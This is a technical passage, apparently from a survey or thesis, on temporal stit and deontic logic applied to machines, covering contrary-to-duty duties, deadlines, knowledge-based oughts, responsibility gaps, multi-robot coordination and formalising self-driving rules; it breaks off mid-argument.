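A contrary-to-duty obligation is what an agent ought to do once it has violated an obligation. The late call worth 4 is a simple case. Temporal stit logic can express it as □(¬*call* → X⊙[robot cstit: *call*]), which means that if the robot does not call now, it ought to call at the next moment. This is consistent with the duty to call now, because the two duties hold at different moments.

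Van Berkel works through a longer case with two agents, John and Paul, who have quarrelled. Each ought to try to make peace, but they reconcile only if both try. They ought to thank each other if they reconcile, and each ought to get help from friends if they don't. John has this follow-up duty even if Paul alone refused to try, so a duty after a violation need not be a penalty for the agent who has it. In van Berkel's model, histories after a reconciliation have values of 3 or 4, and those after a failure have values of 1 or 2.

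The example does not work if every complete history must have the value 0 or 1. The problem arises even with one agent. Suppose the robot ought to call at six, ought to record the call if it has called, and ought to call at seven if it has waited. A real duty at seven requires histories of different value, so the histories after calling must include both a 1 and a 0, and so must the histories after waiting. But then neither calling nor waiting dominates the other at six, and the robot has no duty to call. With only two values, a modeller who keeps the duty at six can have real duties after compliance or after a violation, but not both.

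Three values are enough here, with 2 and 1 after calling and 1 and 0 after waiting. In a longer sequence, if the robot has two choices at each of n successive moments and a real duty at every moment it might reach, the histories need at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 different values, which comes to 513 for ten moments. Horty (2001) prefers fixed values for complete histories because they show that a repaired situation is still worse than one in which nothing went wrong, but this can require many different values. Van Berkel proves that the axioms of his temporal logic are incomplete for models with fixed values of 0 and 1, because the axioms allow John and Paul's case but no such model contains it.

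Many contrary-to-duty rules allow no time between the violation and the follow-up duty. Suppose the robot must not leave the medicine on the table, but if it does, it must leave the medicine in a closed box. The robot then violates the first duty and meets the second in a single choice. Let handing the medicine over be worth 10, leaving it in the box 8, and leaving it in the open 5. Only handing it over is optimal. Because duties are the same on every history through a moment, the robot has no duty to box the medicine even on histories where it leaves it. The formula *leave* → ⊙[robot cstit: *boxed*] is therefore false whenever the robot leaves the medicine.

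Horty's conditional ought, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas include in their language, deals with this case. The formula ⊙([α cstit: A]/B) sets aside every choice with no history on which B is true, compares the remaining choices only on their B-histories, and requires each of the best ones to ensure A. Given that the robot leaves the medicine, it ought to box it, because 8 is more than 5. The operator doesn't help with the late call, because at six the only choice compatible with waiting is to wait, and waiting doesn't ensure a call at seven. A specification therefore needs the conditional ought for repairs that are part of the wrongful act, and X for repairs that come later. Van Berkel does not claim that adding time solves the contrary-to-duty problem in general.

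### Three temporal systems

Logicians had discussed duties in branching time since the start of stit theory, but for a long time no logic that combined stit with temporal operators had a complete set of axioms. In *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, Lorini (2013) gave a complete set for T-STIT, a logic of agency and time. Van Berkel and Lyon added an obligation operator for each agent, and Rong and Ding built a version for time that advances in steps.

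| | Lorini | van Berkel and Lyon | Rong and Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal operators | always in the future, always in the past | the same | next, until |
| Other operators | settled, cstit for each agent and for all agents together | the same, plus "ought" for each agent | the same as van Berkel and Lyon |
| Time | branching, endless, not necessarily in steps | the same | branching, in numbered steps 0, 1, 2, … |
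| Permitted actions | no operator; basic sentences mark violations | ideal histories that form whole choices | actions labelled as allowed, at least one at each moment |
| Results | sound and complete axioms | sound and complete axioms; translation into models with values | sound and complete axioms; decidable |

All three systems use relational models and include an operator [Agt] for what all agents together see to. They include it so that the constraint on undivided histories can be stated as an axiom, F◇φ → ⟨Agt⟩Fφ, where ⟨Agt⟩ is the dual of [Agt]. Under this axiom, if φ will be possible at some later moment, the agents' current joint choice leaves open a history on which φ is later true.

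No formula can directly require that time never loop back on itself, so Lorini, and later van Berkel and Lyon, use a rule of inference instead. The rule introduces a new basic sentence p that is false throughout the present moment and true at every earlier and later one, so p names the present moment. If φ follows from the assumption that p is such a name, then φ can be concluded without that assumption. Rong and Ding don't need this rule because their moments are numbered.

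The two later systems hardly differ on permissions, since Rong and Ding's labels meet the same conditions as van Berkel and Lyon's ideal histories. Rong and Ding's system is usually the better fit for a machine that runs on a clock, because its "next" and "until" operators suit rules with time limits and an algorithm can decide whether a set of rules is consistent. But it has no operator for the past, so a rule about yesterday's missed dose has to be written from yesterday's standpoint, as "if the patient misses a dose, then at the next moment …", or use a basic sentence that records the miss.

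All three also allow models that leave out some of the paths through the tree, which can mislead a modeller. For example, suppose a robot can call or wait at every step. The model contains a history on which it calls at step 0, one on which it calls at step 1, and so on, but not the history on which it waits forever. The robot is able to wait at every step, yet "the robot eventually calls" is settled as true from the beginning. A modeller who wants to know whether a robot can put off a duty forever has to include the history on which it does.

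### Deadlines and commitments

Some duties require an agent to bring something about at some point in the future without saying when. Lorini calls these achievement obligations and treats commitments as achievement obligations that one agent owes to another. Let v mean "i is not fulfilling its commitments to j". Then i has a commitment to j to ensure φ when

□(¬F[i cstit: φ] → Gv) ∧ ¬[i cstit: φ]

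If agent i is committed to agent j to see to φ, then i is not seeing to φ at present, and i is in breach towards j from now on in every history where i never sees to φ. In Lorini's example, a member of a conference committee has agreed to review some articles for the programme chair. The commitment ends when the reviewer does the reviews, and reviews done before the agreement don't count.

If the robot has a commitment to the patient to call a nurse, the commitment remains after an hour's wait whether the late call is worth 2 or 4, because the definition uses marks for breach rather than comparing values. Lorini proves more generally that if an agent i has a commitment to ensure φ, then at some later time i either sees to φ or still has the commitment. By another theorem, if an agent has a commitment to ensure φ and ψ together and now sees to φ, it still has a commitment to ensure ψ. But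 separate commitments don't imply a joint one. For example, someone who has promised to lend a friend a car and a motorbike may lend them on different days.

The definition also has an awkward consequence. Lorini remarks that the persistence result assumes that no event outside the agent's control, such as the chair giving the reviews to someone else, cancels the commitment. If such a cancellation is possible, there is a history on which the reviewer never does the reviews and wrongs nobody, so the formula is false from the start and, by the definition, the reviewer never had a commitment. To avoid this, a modeller would have to add "and the chair never cancels" to the condition for a breach.

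The other problem arises after a breach that nobody can repair. Once the robot has dropped the matter for good, v is true forever on every remaining history. The part of the definition that begins with □ is then true for any φ, so the robot is committed to the patient to do everything it is not doing, including deleting the patient's record. This happens because v covers everything the robot owes the patient. Giving each commitment its own sentence for violations would limit the problem to the commitment that was breached.

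Without a deadline, moreover, no finite log can show that the robot has broken its promise. Lorini leaves deadlines to future work. In Rong and Ding's language, repeated use of X can express them. If one step lasts an hour and Oφ means "the robot ought to see to it that φ", the duty at six to get the dose taken by eight is

O(*taken* ∨ X *taken* ∨ XX *taken*)

For a promise without a date, Rong and Ding write F O[a cstit: φ], which means that at some time agent a ought to see to φ. This is compatible with a having no duty today. For a borrower who must pay interest until the loan is repaid, they write U(q, O[a cstit: p]). By their definition of "until", this means that q holds until a duty to see to p arises. The borrower's rule should instead have the duty first, as in (O *interest*) U *repaid*. Even this version is false if the borrower never repays, since "until" requires the repayment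 to happen.

The deadline formula has a less obvious weakness. A deadline is usually meant to let the agent choose when to act, so a robot that has until eight should be free to wait at six. But waiting doesn't ensure that the patient takes the dose by eight, because the robot might still decide not to call at seven. If waiting is permitted, then a permitted choice fails to ensure what the duty requires, and the formula is false at six. Under this formula, the robot has the duty only once it has no permitted way left to delay. An engineer can express that with a rule that if the patient has not taken the dose and this is the last chance to call, the robot ought to call. Saying that the robot already has a duty at six requires judging more than its choice at six.

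### Judging plans

Horty defines the strategic ought in terms of plans, which he calls strategies. Within some part of the tree, a plan assigns the agent a choice at each moment it might reach by following the plan. The plan leaves open the histories on which the agent follows it. Horty compares plans by the values of the histories they leave open, and the agent strategically ought to see to it that A if every optimal plan guarantees A.

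Suppose the patient is tired at six and would welcome a nurse at seven. Calling now is worth 6, waiting and then calling is worth 9, and waiting and then dropping the matter is worth 0. Under the ordinary ought, calling now yields 6, while waiting could yield 9 or 0. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are permitted, and the robot has no duty at six to ensure that the patient takes the dose. The strategic ought compares the three plans, and waiting and then calling is best. In this sense, the robot ought to wait, and it also ought to ensure that the patient takes the dose, a duty with room for delay that the deadline formula could not express.

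The result depends on how far ahead the plans reach. If they end at six, the strategic ought matches the ordinary one. The strategic ought also does not preserve a duty after neglect. With the original values, a late call is worth 2 and dropping the matter is worth 3, so if the robot has waited, its best remaining plan at seven is to drop the matter.

Philosophers disagree about whether what an agent ought to do now depends on what it would later choose. Suppose the robot would in fact drop the matter at seven, because other jobs always fill its schedule by then. Possibilists say that it should still wait, since waiting is part of the best plan open to it and nothing prevents it from carrying the plan out. Actualists say that it should call now, because waiting would lead to 0. Both views have uncomfortable consequences. An unreliable robot that follows the possibilist advice ends up with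 the worst outcome, while on the actualist view the robot's own unreliability excuses it from the better plan. The ordinary ought matches neither view, because it leaves the robot's choice at seven open, much as it would a choice by someone else.

For a machine, part of this dispute becomes a question of fact. If the robot calls at seven with probability r after waiting, then waiting has an expected value of 9r, which exceeds the 6 from calling now only when r is above two thirds. An engineer can estimate r from logs or, better, inspect the program. If the program always calls at seven after waiting, the engineer can delete the history in which the robot waits and then doesn't call. Waiting then always yields 9 and dominates calling now, so the ordinary and strategic oughts both require the robot to wait. But the smaller model leaves out the possibility that the robot fails to call at seven,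 so it stays accurate only as long as no update, flat battery or more urgent job can stop the call.

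## Permissions when the agent lacks knowledge or acts with others

The dominance test allows for uncertainty about what other agents are about to do, but not for uncertainty about what has already happened. Horty exposed this gap with a set of betting puzzles. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) discusses a version in which a coin has landed but is still hidden, and an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline to bet.

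| | The coin shows heads | The coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Decline | 5 | 5 |

Because the coin has landed, the columns represent two moments, and the agent doesn't know which one it is at. At each moment, the only optimal choice is to bet on the side the coin shows, so the agent ought to see to it that it wins. The agent knows this because it is true at both moments, but it doesn't know which bet would win. Declining to bet is forbidden, although betting could leave the agent with nothing.

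If another person instead chose heads or tails at the moment the agent bet, the columns would be states, and the dominance test would permit all three choices. It is strange that the agent's duties should differ when it would know no more than before.

The medication robot faces the same problem when two boxes have lost their labels. One box holds the patient's tablets and the other holds someone else's. Suppose giving the right tablet is worth 10, giving the wrong one is worth 0, and delaying to ask the pharmacist is worth 5. Horty's original test then forbids the robot to ask.

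### Comparing actions across moments

The remedy is to compare each action with its counterparts at all the moments the agent cannot tell apart. Betting on heads is worth 10 at one moment and 0 at the other, betting on tails is worth 0 and 10, and declining is worth 5 at both. No action is at least as good as another at both moments, so all three are permitted, though this result depends on the value of declining.

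| Value of declining | Horty's original test | Comparison across both moments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent must win. | The agent must bet, on either side. |
| 5 | The agent must win. | All three choices are permitted. |
| 10 | The agent must not make the losing bet. | The agent must decline. |

In a stit model, betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are two different sets of histories, so the model needs a way to record that these choices are counterparts. In 2017, John Horty and Eric Pacuit proposed labelling choices with action types. A type is a repeatable kind of action, such as "bet on heads", and a token is a single performance of it. One type is at least as good as another if performing it is at least as good at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from the present one.

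This solves the puzzles, but Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, and his earlier paper with Broersen identify several technical costs:

- The agent's uncertainty has to be between whole moments. The ordinary knowledge operator then covers only what is settled, so an agent that bets on heads doesn't "know" that it has done so. The logic needs another operator for what an agent knows in acting.
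- The same types must be available at moments the agent cannot tell apart. No formula can state this requirement, because the types are not part of the language.
- Nobody has established whether the logic has a complete set of axioms.

Horty's ranking of types also drops the state-by-state comparison. In the bedside model, this again permits the robot to leave the medicine on the table, because handing it over dominates leaving it there only when the two are compared separately for each response from the patient.

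### Objective and subjective oughts

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca avoid using types by placing the agent's uncertainty between indices instead of moments. The agent can't tell betting on heads at one moment from betting on heads at the other, but it can tell either from betting on tails. A choice's counterpart at another moment is the set of histories there that the agent can't distinguish from those in the choice.

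They then distinguish two oughts. The objective ought is Horty's original, which evaluates choices at the actual moment. The subjective ought, written here as ⊙ˢ, applies to whatever all the subjectively optimal choices and their counterparts ensure. A choice is subjectively optimal if no other choice dominates it across all the moments the agent cannot tell apart. The robot with the unlabelled boxes objectively ought to give the right tablet, but subjectively it may ask the pharmacist.

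Let [i knows: A] mean that A is true at every index that agent i cannot distinguish from the actual one. (The usual symbol is K, which already stands for the robot's choices here.) An agent *knowingly* sees to it that A when [i knows: [i cstit: A]] is true. The models meet two conditions:

- [i knows: A] → [i cstit: A]. An agent knows only what its own choice guarantees, so it cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment.
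- ◇[i knows: A] → [i knows: ◇A]. If an agent could knowingly bring something about, it knows that this result is possible.

The agent then always knows its subjective duties and can always fulfil them knowingly. Neither is guaranteed for objective duties. The two kinds of duty don't imply each other, but they never conflict. With finitely many choices, this is because at least one choice is always optimal by both tests. Any choice that subjectively dominates an objectively optimal one must also be objectively optimal, so a finite chain of such improvements, starting from an objectively optimal choice, ends in a choice that passes both tests.

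The distinction matters for permissions as well. For the robot, WE(*right tablet*), the weak permission to ensure the right tablet, is true by either standard, because opening the correct box is permitted and ensures that result. The robot cannot make deliberate use of this permission. An engineer who wants a usable one can write

◇(d ∧ [robot knows: [robot cstit: A]])

where d again means that the robot's choice is permitted. Under the subjective standard, this formula is false for "the patient gets the right tablet" and true for "no wrong tablet reaches the patient", which the robot can ensure by asking.

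The account without types also has drawbacks. Ramírez Abarca gives complete axioms for each ought separately. He and Broersen have axioms for the two together, but these are complete only for models that assign every history two values, one for each ought. Those values can be unrelated, so the same history could have a high objective value and a low subjective one. It is an open question whether a complete set of axioms exists for both oughts with a single value per history.

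Horty's results do not require types, however. Ramírez Abarca proves that every model with types and finitely many choices can be translated into a model without types that gives the same answers, provided the subjective ranking also ignores states. His own ranking restores the comparison by states, which the 2018 version lacked. Types may still suit engineers, since a controller's commands are already action types. The stronger reason to avoid types is that one may want to prove results about the rules.

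### Oughts based on belief

Comparing actions across moments uses no probabilities, and sometimes it permits too much. In a puzzle by Derek Parfit, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and rescuers don't know which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. Most people think the rescuers ought to block neither. Under the subjective ought, they have no duty to block a shaft, but they also have no duty to leave both open, because saving nine in either case does not dominate saving ten in one case and nobody in the other.

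In 2021 Ramírez Abarca and Broersen added an ought based on expected value. The agent assigns probabilities to the indices it considers possible, and it ought to ensure whatever follows from every choice with the highest expected value. If the rescuers think each shaft equally likely, blocking either has an expected value of 5 and blocking neither has 9, so they must block neither. Blocking a shaft becomes obligatory only when they are more than 90 per cent sure that the miners are in it.

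The three standards can give three different answers in the same situation. In an example from Ramírez Abarca's thesis, a doctor must decide whether to give a patient an anaesthetic that is fatal if taken after a meal. The doctor is 90 per cent sure that the patient has not eaten, but the patient has.

| | Not eaten (0.9) | Eaten (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
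| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Objectively, the doctor ought to withhold the anaesthetic. Subjectively, both choices are permitted. On the basis of belief, the doctor ought to give it, and knows this. Ramírez Abarca takes this as a good reason to excuse the doctor from moral responsibility for the death. But the excuse depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If a death counts as −10, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of −0.1, and the doctor ought to withhold it on the basis of belief as well as objectively.

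The ought based on belief can directly contradict the objective ought, but the subjective ought never does. The belief-based ought can also contradict the subjective ought, because the agent's probabilities may depend on its own choice, as in the case of the proud patient. A specification for a machine therefore has to state which ought it uses. The objective ought suits an investigation of what went wrong, but a controller can't follow it because it lacks the necessary information.

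### Knowing and reckless violations

Criminal law also distinguishes what someone did from what they knew. American law grades the guilty mind, or *mens rea*, by whether the person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. The lowest grade is strict liability, where the person's state of mind is irrelevant. In *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, Broersen (2009) expresses several of these grades as different kinds of obligation.

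Let S be "no wrong tablet reaches the patient" and let V be "a violation has occurred". Broersen uses xstit, so both concern the next moment. In his basic form of strict liability, the robot's duty to ensure S is

□(¬[robot xstit: S] → [robot xstit: V])

Whatever the robot knows, any choice that fails to ensure S is a violation. The other duties keep this form but change what triggers the violation:

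- Reckless: the robot does not knowingly ensure S.
- Strict but weaker: the robot ensures ¬S.
- Intermediate: the robot knows that it is not ensuring S.
- Knowing: the robot knowingly ensures ¬S.

Applied to the two boxes, these duties differ on whether the same conduct is a violation.

| What the robot does | Reckless | Strict | Strict but weaker | Intermediate | Knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
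| Asks the pharmacist | no | no | no | no | no |
| Guesses and is right | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Guesses and is wrong | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lets the patient pick a box | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gives a tablet it knows is wrong | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The intermediate grade covers an agent that knowingly fails to prevent a result but does not bring it about. This grade is not in the legal list, and Broersen found it by varying the formulas.

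The table also shows a mismatch with the law. Broersen describes strict liability as the most demanding grade because it allows no excuse based on the agent's state of mind. But his duty against recklessness is stricter, since an agent violates it even when it guesses correctly. A court would normally require some harm, whereas an engineer may well prefer Broersen's formula, because a robot that guesses correctly today will guess wrongly another day.

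Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have realised. It has no formula of its own, and Broersen groups it with strict liability because the agent's actual knowledge doesn't matter. For a robot, one could instead ask what a reference robot whose sensors all work would have known.

Under each of these definitions, every choice open to the agent could be a violation. If the duty against recklessness required the patient to receive the *right* tablet at the next moment, the robot could not knowingly comply, and even asking the pharmacist would be a violation. A specification should add the condition that the agent can knowingly do what the duty requires.

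The robot might also not know the rule. Broersen handles this case by replacing [robot xstit: V] with [robot knows: [robot xstit: V]]. The duty is then one the robot knows it has, because the robot would be aware of the violation as well as the act.

### Degrees of responsibility

Broersen left out acting purposely because his logic had no operator for intention. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds operators for intention, belief and all three oughts. It distinguishes causal, informational and motivational responsibility, each with an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions.

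| Responsibility of i for A | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | i sees to it that A | A is true, and i does not see to it that ¬A |
| Informational | i knowingly sees to it that A | A is true, and i knows that it does not see to it that ¬A |
| Motivational | i intends to see to it that A | A is true, and i intends not to see to it that ¬A |

A robot that guesses wrongly has active causal responsibility for giving the wrong tablet, but not active informational responsibility, because it didn't know which tablet it was giving. If it lets the patient pick and the patient picks wrongly, the robot has passive informational responsibility.

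The passive causal form is too broad. If an agent sees to it that ¬A, then ¬A is true, so when A is true, no agent sees to it that ¬A. The second half of the definition therefore adds nothing, and every agent in the model is passively responsible for everything that happens, even a robot switched off in another building. Requiring that the agent was able to prevent A, written ◇[i cstit: ¬A], removes these cases.

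The oughts determine whether responsibility deserves praise or blame. Suppose all three oughts require an agent to ensure A. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give the agent the least praise if it ensures A without knowing or intending it, more if it intends A without knowing that it succeeds, still more if it knowingly ensures A without intending to, and the most if it ensures A both knowingly and intentionally. They rank blame for failing to ensure A in a similar way. If none of the three oughts requires A, the agent gets neither praise nor blame for ensuring it.

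Intention is the hardest of these notions to apply to a machine. The logic represents an agent's intentions as sets of indices and requires any two non-empty sets to overlap, which rules out contradictory intentions. It does not determine which sets represent a particular robot's intentions. If a program searches for ways to reach an explicit goal, that goal is an obvious candidate, but a controller without explicit goals has no obvious candidate.

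### What two robots may do together

Suppose two robots have to move a hospital bed, and each can head for the lift (A) or the ramp (B). If both head for the lift, the bed arrives quickly, which is worth 10. If both head for the ramp, it arrives late, which is worth 6. If they pull in different directions, it doesn't move.

| | Robot 2: lift | Robot 2: ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: lift | 10 | 0 |
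| Robot 1: ramp | 0 | 6 |

The lift is better for robot 1 if robot 2 heads for the lift, and the ramp is better if robot 2 heads for the ramp. Neither choice dominates, so robot 1 may take either, and the same is true of robot 2.

Horty extended the dominance test to groups, as Ramírez Abarca explains. A group's joint choice is the set of histories that remain possible given all its members' choices, and the states are the combinations of choices by agents outside the group. Here nobody is outside the group, so there is only one state, and the joint choices are worth 10, 0, 0 and 6. The two robots together ought to head for the lift, although neither has an individual duty to do so.

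Since agents choose independently, all four combinations are possible. Each combines two individually permitted actions, but three of them are forbidden to the pair. In one of those three, both robots head for the ramp, and neither could do better by changing only its own choice.

Conversely, a group can do what it ought to do while one of its members does not. Suppose the bed arrives equally fast, for a value of 10, whenever robot 2 heads for the lift, because robot 1 can then help from either side. If robot 2 heads for the ramp, the outcome is worth 5 if robot 1 goes there too and 0 if robot 1 goes to the lift. Robot 1 is therefore forbidden to head for the lift, since the ramp is just as good when robot 2 heads for the lift and better when robot 2 heads for the ramp. The pair may still both head for the lift, because no joint choice is worth more than 10.

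A group's duty also depends on who belongs to it. If the original values hold but a porter may be using the lift, the lift is worth 10 to the pair of robots when it is free and 0 when it is not, while the ramp is worth 6 either way. Pulling in different directions is still dominated, so the pair ought to choose the same route but may choose either. The group of all three ought to have the porter leave the lift free and the robots use it.

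### Separate rules for several machines

An engineer who checks each robot separately will find that both obey their rules, even though the bed hasn't moved. A simple remedy in this case is to permit each robot only to lift, so that the joint rule follows from the individual ones.

Other joint rules are harder to divide into rules for individual robots. Individual rules give each robot a set of permitted actions, and the robots obey the rules whichever of these actions each one takes. Suppose exactly one of two robots should enter a small lift. If each robot may enter or wait, the rules also allow both to enter or both to wait. The only individual rules that exclude these two outcomes assign fixed roles, so that one robot always enters and the other always waits. A rule that leaves the roles open has to mention both robots, or the robots need a signal that assigns each one its role.

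If the robots move the bed in turn and robot 2 sees what robot 1 has done, robot 2 ought to choose the same route. Robot 1 may still choose the ramp, however, because when it chooses, the lift leaves open outcomes worth 10 and 0, and the ramp leaves open outcomes worth 0 and 6. Robot 1 has a duty to choose the lift only if the engineer can rely on robot 2 to follow and deletes the histories in which it doesn't. The lift is then worth 10 and the ramp 6.

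Both robots can end up taking the worse route because of what they believe about each other. If each thinks the other will take the lift with probability p, the lift has an expected value of 10p and the ramp 6(1 − p), which are equal at p = 0.375. Two robots that have mostly seen others use the ramp might both estimate p at 0.3. The ramp then has an expected value of 4.2 and the lift 3, so by the standard of expected value each robot ought to take the ramp, and the pair ends up with 6 instead of 10.

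When the bed doesn't move, it may be impossible to hold either robot responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Neither robot had such an action, so there is a responsibility gap. If robot 2 sees robot 1's choice first, it can always prevent the failure by following, so there is no gap.

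Such a gap can remain even when agents take turns. In many American states, sparing a prisoner on death row requires the agreement of both a clemency board and the governor. If the board acts first and refuses, neither is responsible in this sense, because the governor can no longer prevent the execution and the board could not have guaranteed clemency by agreeing. The opposite problem is diffusion, where several agents are each responsible. If fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, and both do, each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, and each can blame the other.

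Hospitals could test for gaps and diffusion before deploying several robots, but the test may be slow. Jiang and Naumov prove that, when a formula describes which combinations of actions are acceptable, deciding whether a mechanism is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete and deciding whether it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete. Both problems are probably harder than checking whether ordinary propositional rules are consistent.

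Groups that lack knowledge combine both difficulties, and the logic for them is less developed. Broersen's 2009 system has operators for what groups do, but its operators for knowledge and obligation apply only to individuals. He leaves the group versions open because there are several kinds of group knowledge. For example, if one robot knows that the lift is broken and another knows that the ramp is blocked, together they have enough information to conclude that the bed can't be moved, but neither robot knows it.

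## Writing rules for machines as formulas

The fullest set of rules for a machine in this logic is probably the one that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote for self-driving cars. They started from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division for rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. RSS has six rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
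3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.
6. You need not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes.

Mobileye wrote these rules as equations of motion. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead wrote formulas for the part of the software that makes decisions such as "change lanes" or "turn right". They left out rules 4 and 5 as too vague.

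In their logic, duties depend on the values in the model, so a specification that includes ⊙[α cstit: A] requires the values of car α to make A obligatory.

### Hitting the car ahead

Let φ mean "α hits the car ahead". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give two versions of rule 1, which we can call the prevention rule and the refraining rule:

- Prevention: ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ]
- Refraining: ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]

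The prevention rule requires every optimal choice to ensure that there is no collision, while the refraining rule requires only that no optimal choice deliberately ensures a collision. In Shi's terms, prevention is ¬WA(φ), and refraining is ¬WE(φ) unless a collision is already settled.

| Situation | Prevention | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| There is no car ahead | true, trivially | true, trivially |
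| Every optimal choice ensures no collision | true | true |
| An optimal choice leaves a collision possible, but none ensures one | false | true |
| An optimal choice ensures a collision that was not inevitable | false | false |
| A collision is inevitable | false | true, trivially |

The prevention rule lapses in the last row, so the car's software has to work out when it no longer applies. The refraining rule stays true there because the collision is settled, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest this might save computation.

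The third row covers most driving, since no single choice can guarantee that a long journey will be free of collisions. Under Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's definitions, the prevention rule is false in this situation, although they write that the car would keep violating it. Some choice is always optimal, and if that choice doesn't ensure ¬φ, the car has no duty to ensure ¬φ. An inspector would therefore find no violations.

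The refraining rule still applies on a long journey but requires very little. A car driving two metres behind a lorry doesn't ensure a collision, because the lorry may never brake. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave collision avoidance to a faster, lower-level controller, so a component that the formula doesn't describe is responsible for most of the car's safe driving.

A rule about the gap would be more useful than either version. Let s mean "α could still stop in time if the car ahead braked". The duty ⊙[α cstit: Xs], applied at every moment, forbids tailgating, and a car that starts with enough room can meet it one step at a time.

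### Reckless cut-ins

For rule 2, let ψ be "α cuts in without being reckless" and ψᵣ "α cuts in recklessly". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write

⊙[α cstit: G(ψ ∨ ψᵣ → ¬ψᵣ)]

The part in brackets is true exactly when ψᵣ is false, so the formula reduces to ⊙[α cstit: G¬ψᵣ]. This means the car ought to ensure that it never cuts in recklessly. Whoever decides when the basic sentence ψᵣ is true decides what counts as reckless.

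The position of G causes a problem because it requires every optimal choice now to guarantee the car's good conduct forever. A car that drives carefully today can still cut in recklessly tomorrow, and the histories on which it does so pass through today's choice. The formula is therefore false of any car that will be free to misbehave later, however well it drives. The deadline formula for the medication robot failed in the same way.

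It is better to require ⊙[α cstit: X¬ψᵣ] at every moment the car can reach. The language of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allows X but not G in front of an ought, so an engineer would have to check this formula separately for each state of the car.

### Right of way

Rule 3 prohibits taking the right of way, but traffic stops if nobody gives it either. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a requirement that some car receive it, which they treat separately from the prohibition.

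Let p mean "α drives through the junction" and g "every other car gives α the right of way". A car takes the right of way when p is true and g is false, so a natural way to write the prohibition is ⊙[α cstit: ¬p ∨ g]. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show what happens when the car slides towards the junction on a wet road and can't stop:

1. By the rule, every optimal choice ensures ¬p ∨ g.
2. The car can't stop, so ¬p is false on every history.
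3. Every optimal choice therefore ensures g, which means that the car ought to see to it that everyone else gives way.

They call this duty unreasonable, because a car has no control over whether others yield. Their replacement is meant to be more passive, so that a car without the right of way simply stays put. With g now a basic sentence meaning "α has the right of way", they write

⊙[α cstit: G(¬g → ¬p)]

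But ¬g → ¬p is logically equivalent to ¬p ∨ g, so the new formula has the same defect as the old one. Since G covers the present moment, the same three steps lead to the conclusion that the sliding car ought to see to it that it has the right of way.

Horty's ought implies ability, so if the sliding car can't make others yield, the rule is false at that moment and step 1 fails. The unreasonable duty arises if the car *can* force others to yield, for instance by swerving across both lanes, and doing so is optimal. It also arises if an engineer enters the rule as a fixed premise in a theorem prover, because the premise then stays in force even when the road is wet.

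Adding a condition about ability removes the problem:

¬g ∧ ◇[α cstit: X¬p] → ⊙[α cstit: X¬p]

If the car lacks the right of way and can stay out of the junction at the next moment, it ought to stay out. The rule doesn't cover a car that can't stop. The formula needs X because Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assign basic sentences to moments, so whether the car is in the junction now is already settled when it chooses.

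In the formalization, the positive half of rule 3 is a duty of the whole group of cars, ⊙[*Agents* cstit: g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ …], where gₙ means that car n has the right of way. If four cars reach a crossroads together and all wait, they obey the prohibition but, as a group, break this duty. The formula doesn't determine which car should go, so the cars still need a signal or a convention.

### Permission to drive assertively

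Mobileye added rule 6 because overcautious cars would block traffic. The rule gives a permission, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read it as permission not to drive conservatively. To drive conservatively here is to stay out of the other lane until the car already there gives way, even if that never happens. They write this as g R ¬p, where p now means "α moves over" and R is the temporal operator "release". Apart from a detail of timing, it follows the same pattern as the drawer that stays locked unless a nurse approves. Let χ abbreviate g R ¬p and let w mean "α wants to change lanes". Rule 6 becomes

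P([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: χ]]/w)

P is the dual of the conditional ought, so the formula is true when at least one of the best choices compatible with w does not deliberately ensure χ. A choice that admits a statement about what the agent sees to also ensures it, so the two conditions coincide here.

Suppose the car can wait, edge towards the gap with its indicator on, or push in. Waiting ensures χ, and pushing in ensures ¬χ. Edging ensures neither, because the result depends on when the other driver makes room. The permission is true if edging or pushing in is among the best choices, but it doesn't oblige the car to do either. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas contrast this with a permission to drive aggressively, P[α cstit: [α dstit: ¬χ]], which is true only if pushing in is among the best choices. On this account, an aggressive driver ensures that the car moves over before anyone gives way, while an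 assertive driver leaves open whether that happens.

The permission can be true even when α can't use it. If other cars leave α no option but to wait, χ is settled and α can't deliberately ensure it. In one controller that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked, the permission held only for this reason. Adding ◇¬χ to the rule would exclude such cases. The condition w describes the present moment, so it is true on every history or on none. When the car wants to change lanes, the conditional permission is therefore the same as the unconditional one.

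There is a more serious conflict between this permission and the formula for rule 3. Suppose that drivers give way at least one step before α moves over, and that α hasn't yet started to move:

1. By rule 3, every optimal choice ensures that α moves over only while it has the right of way.
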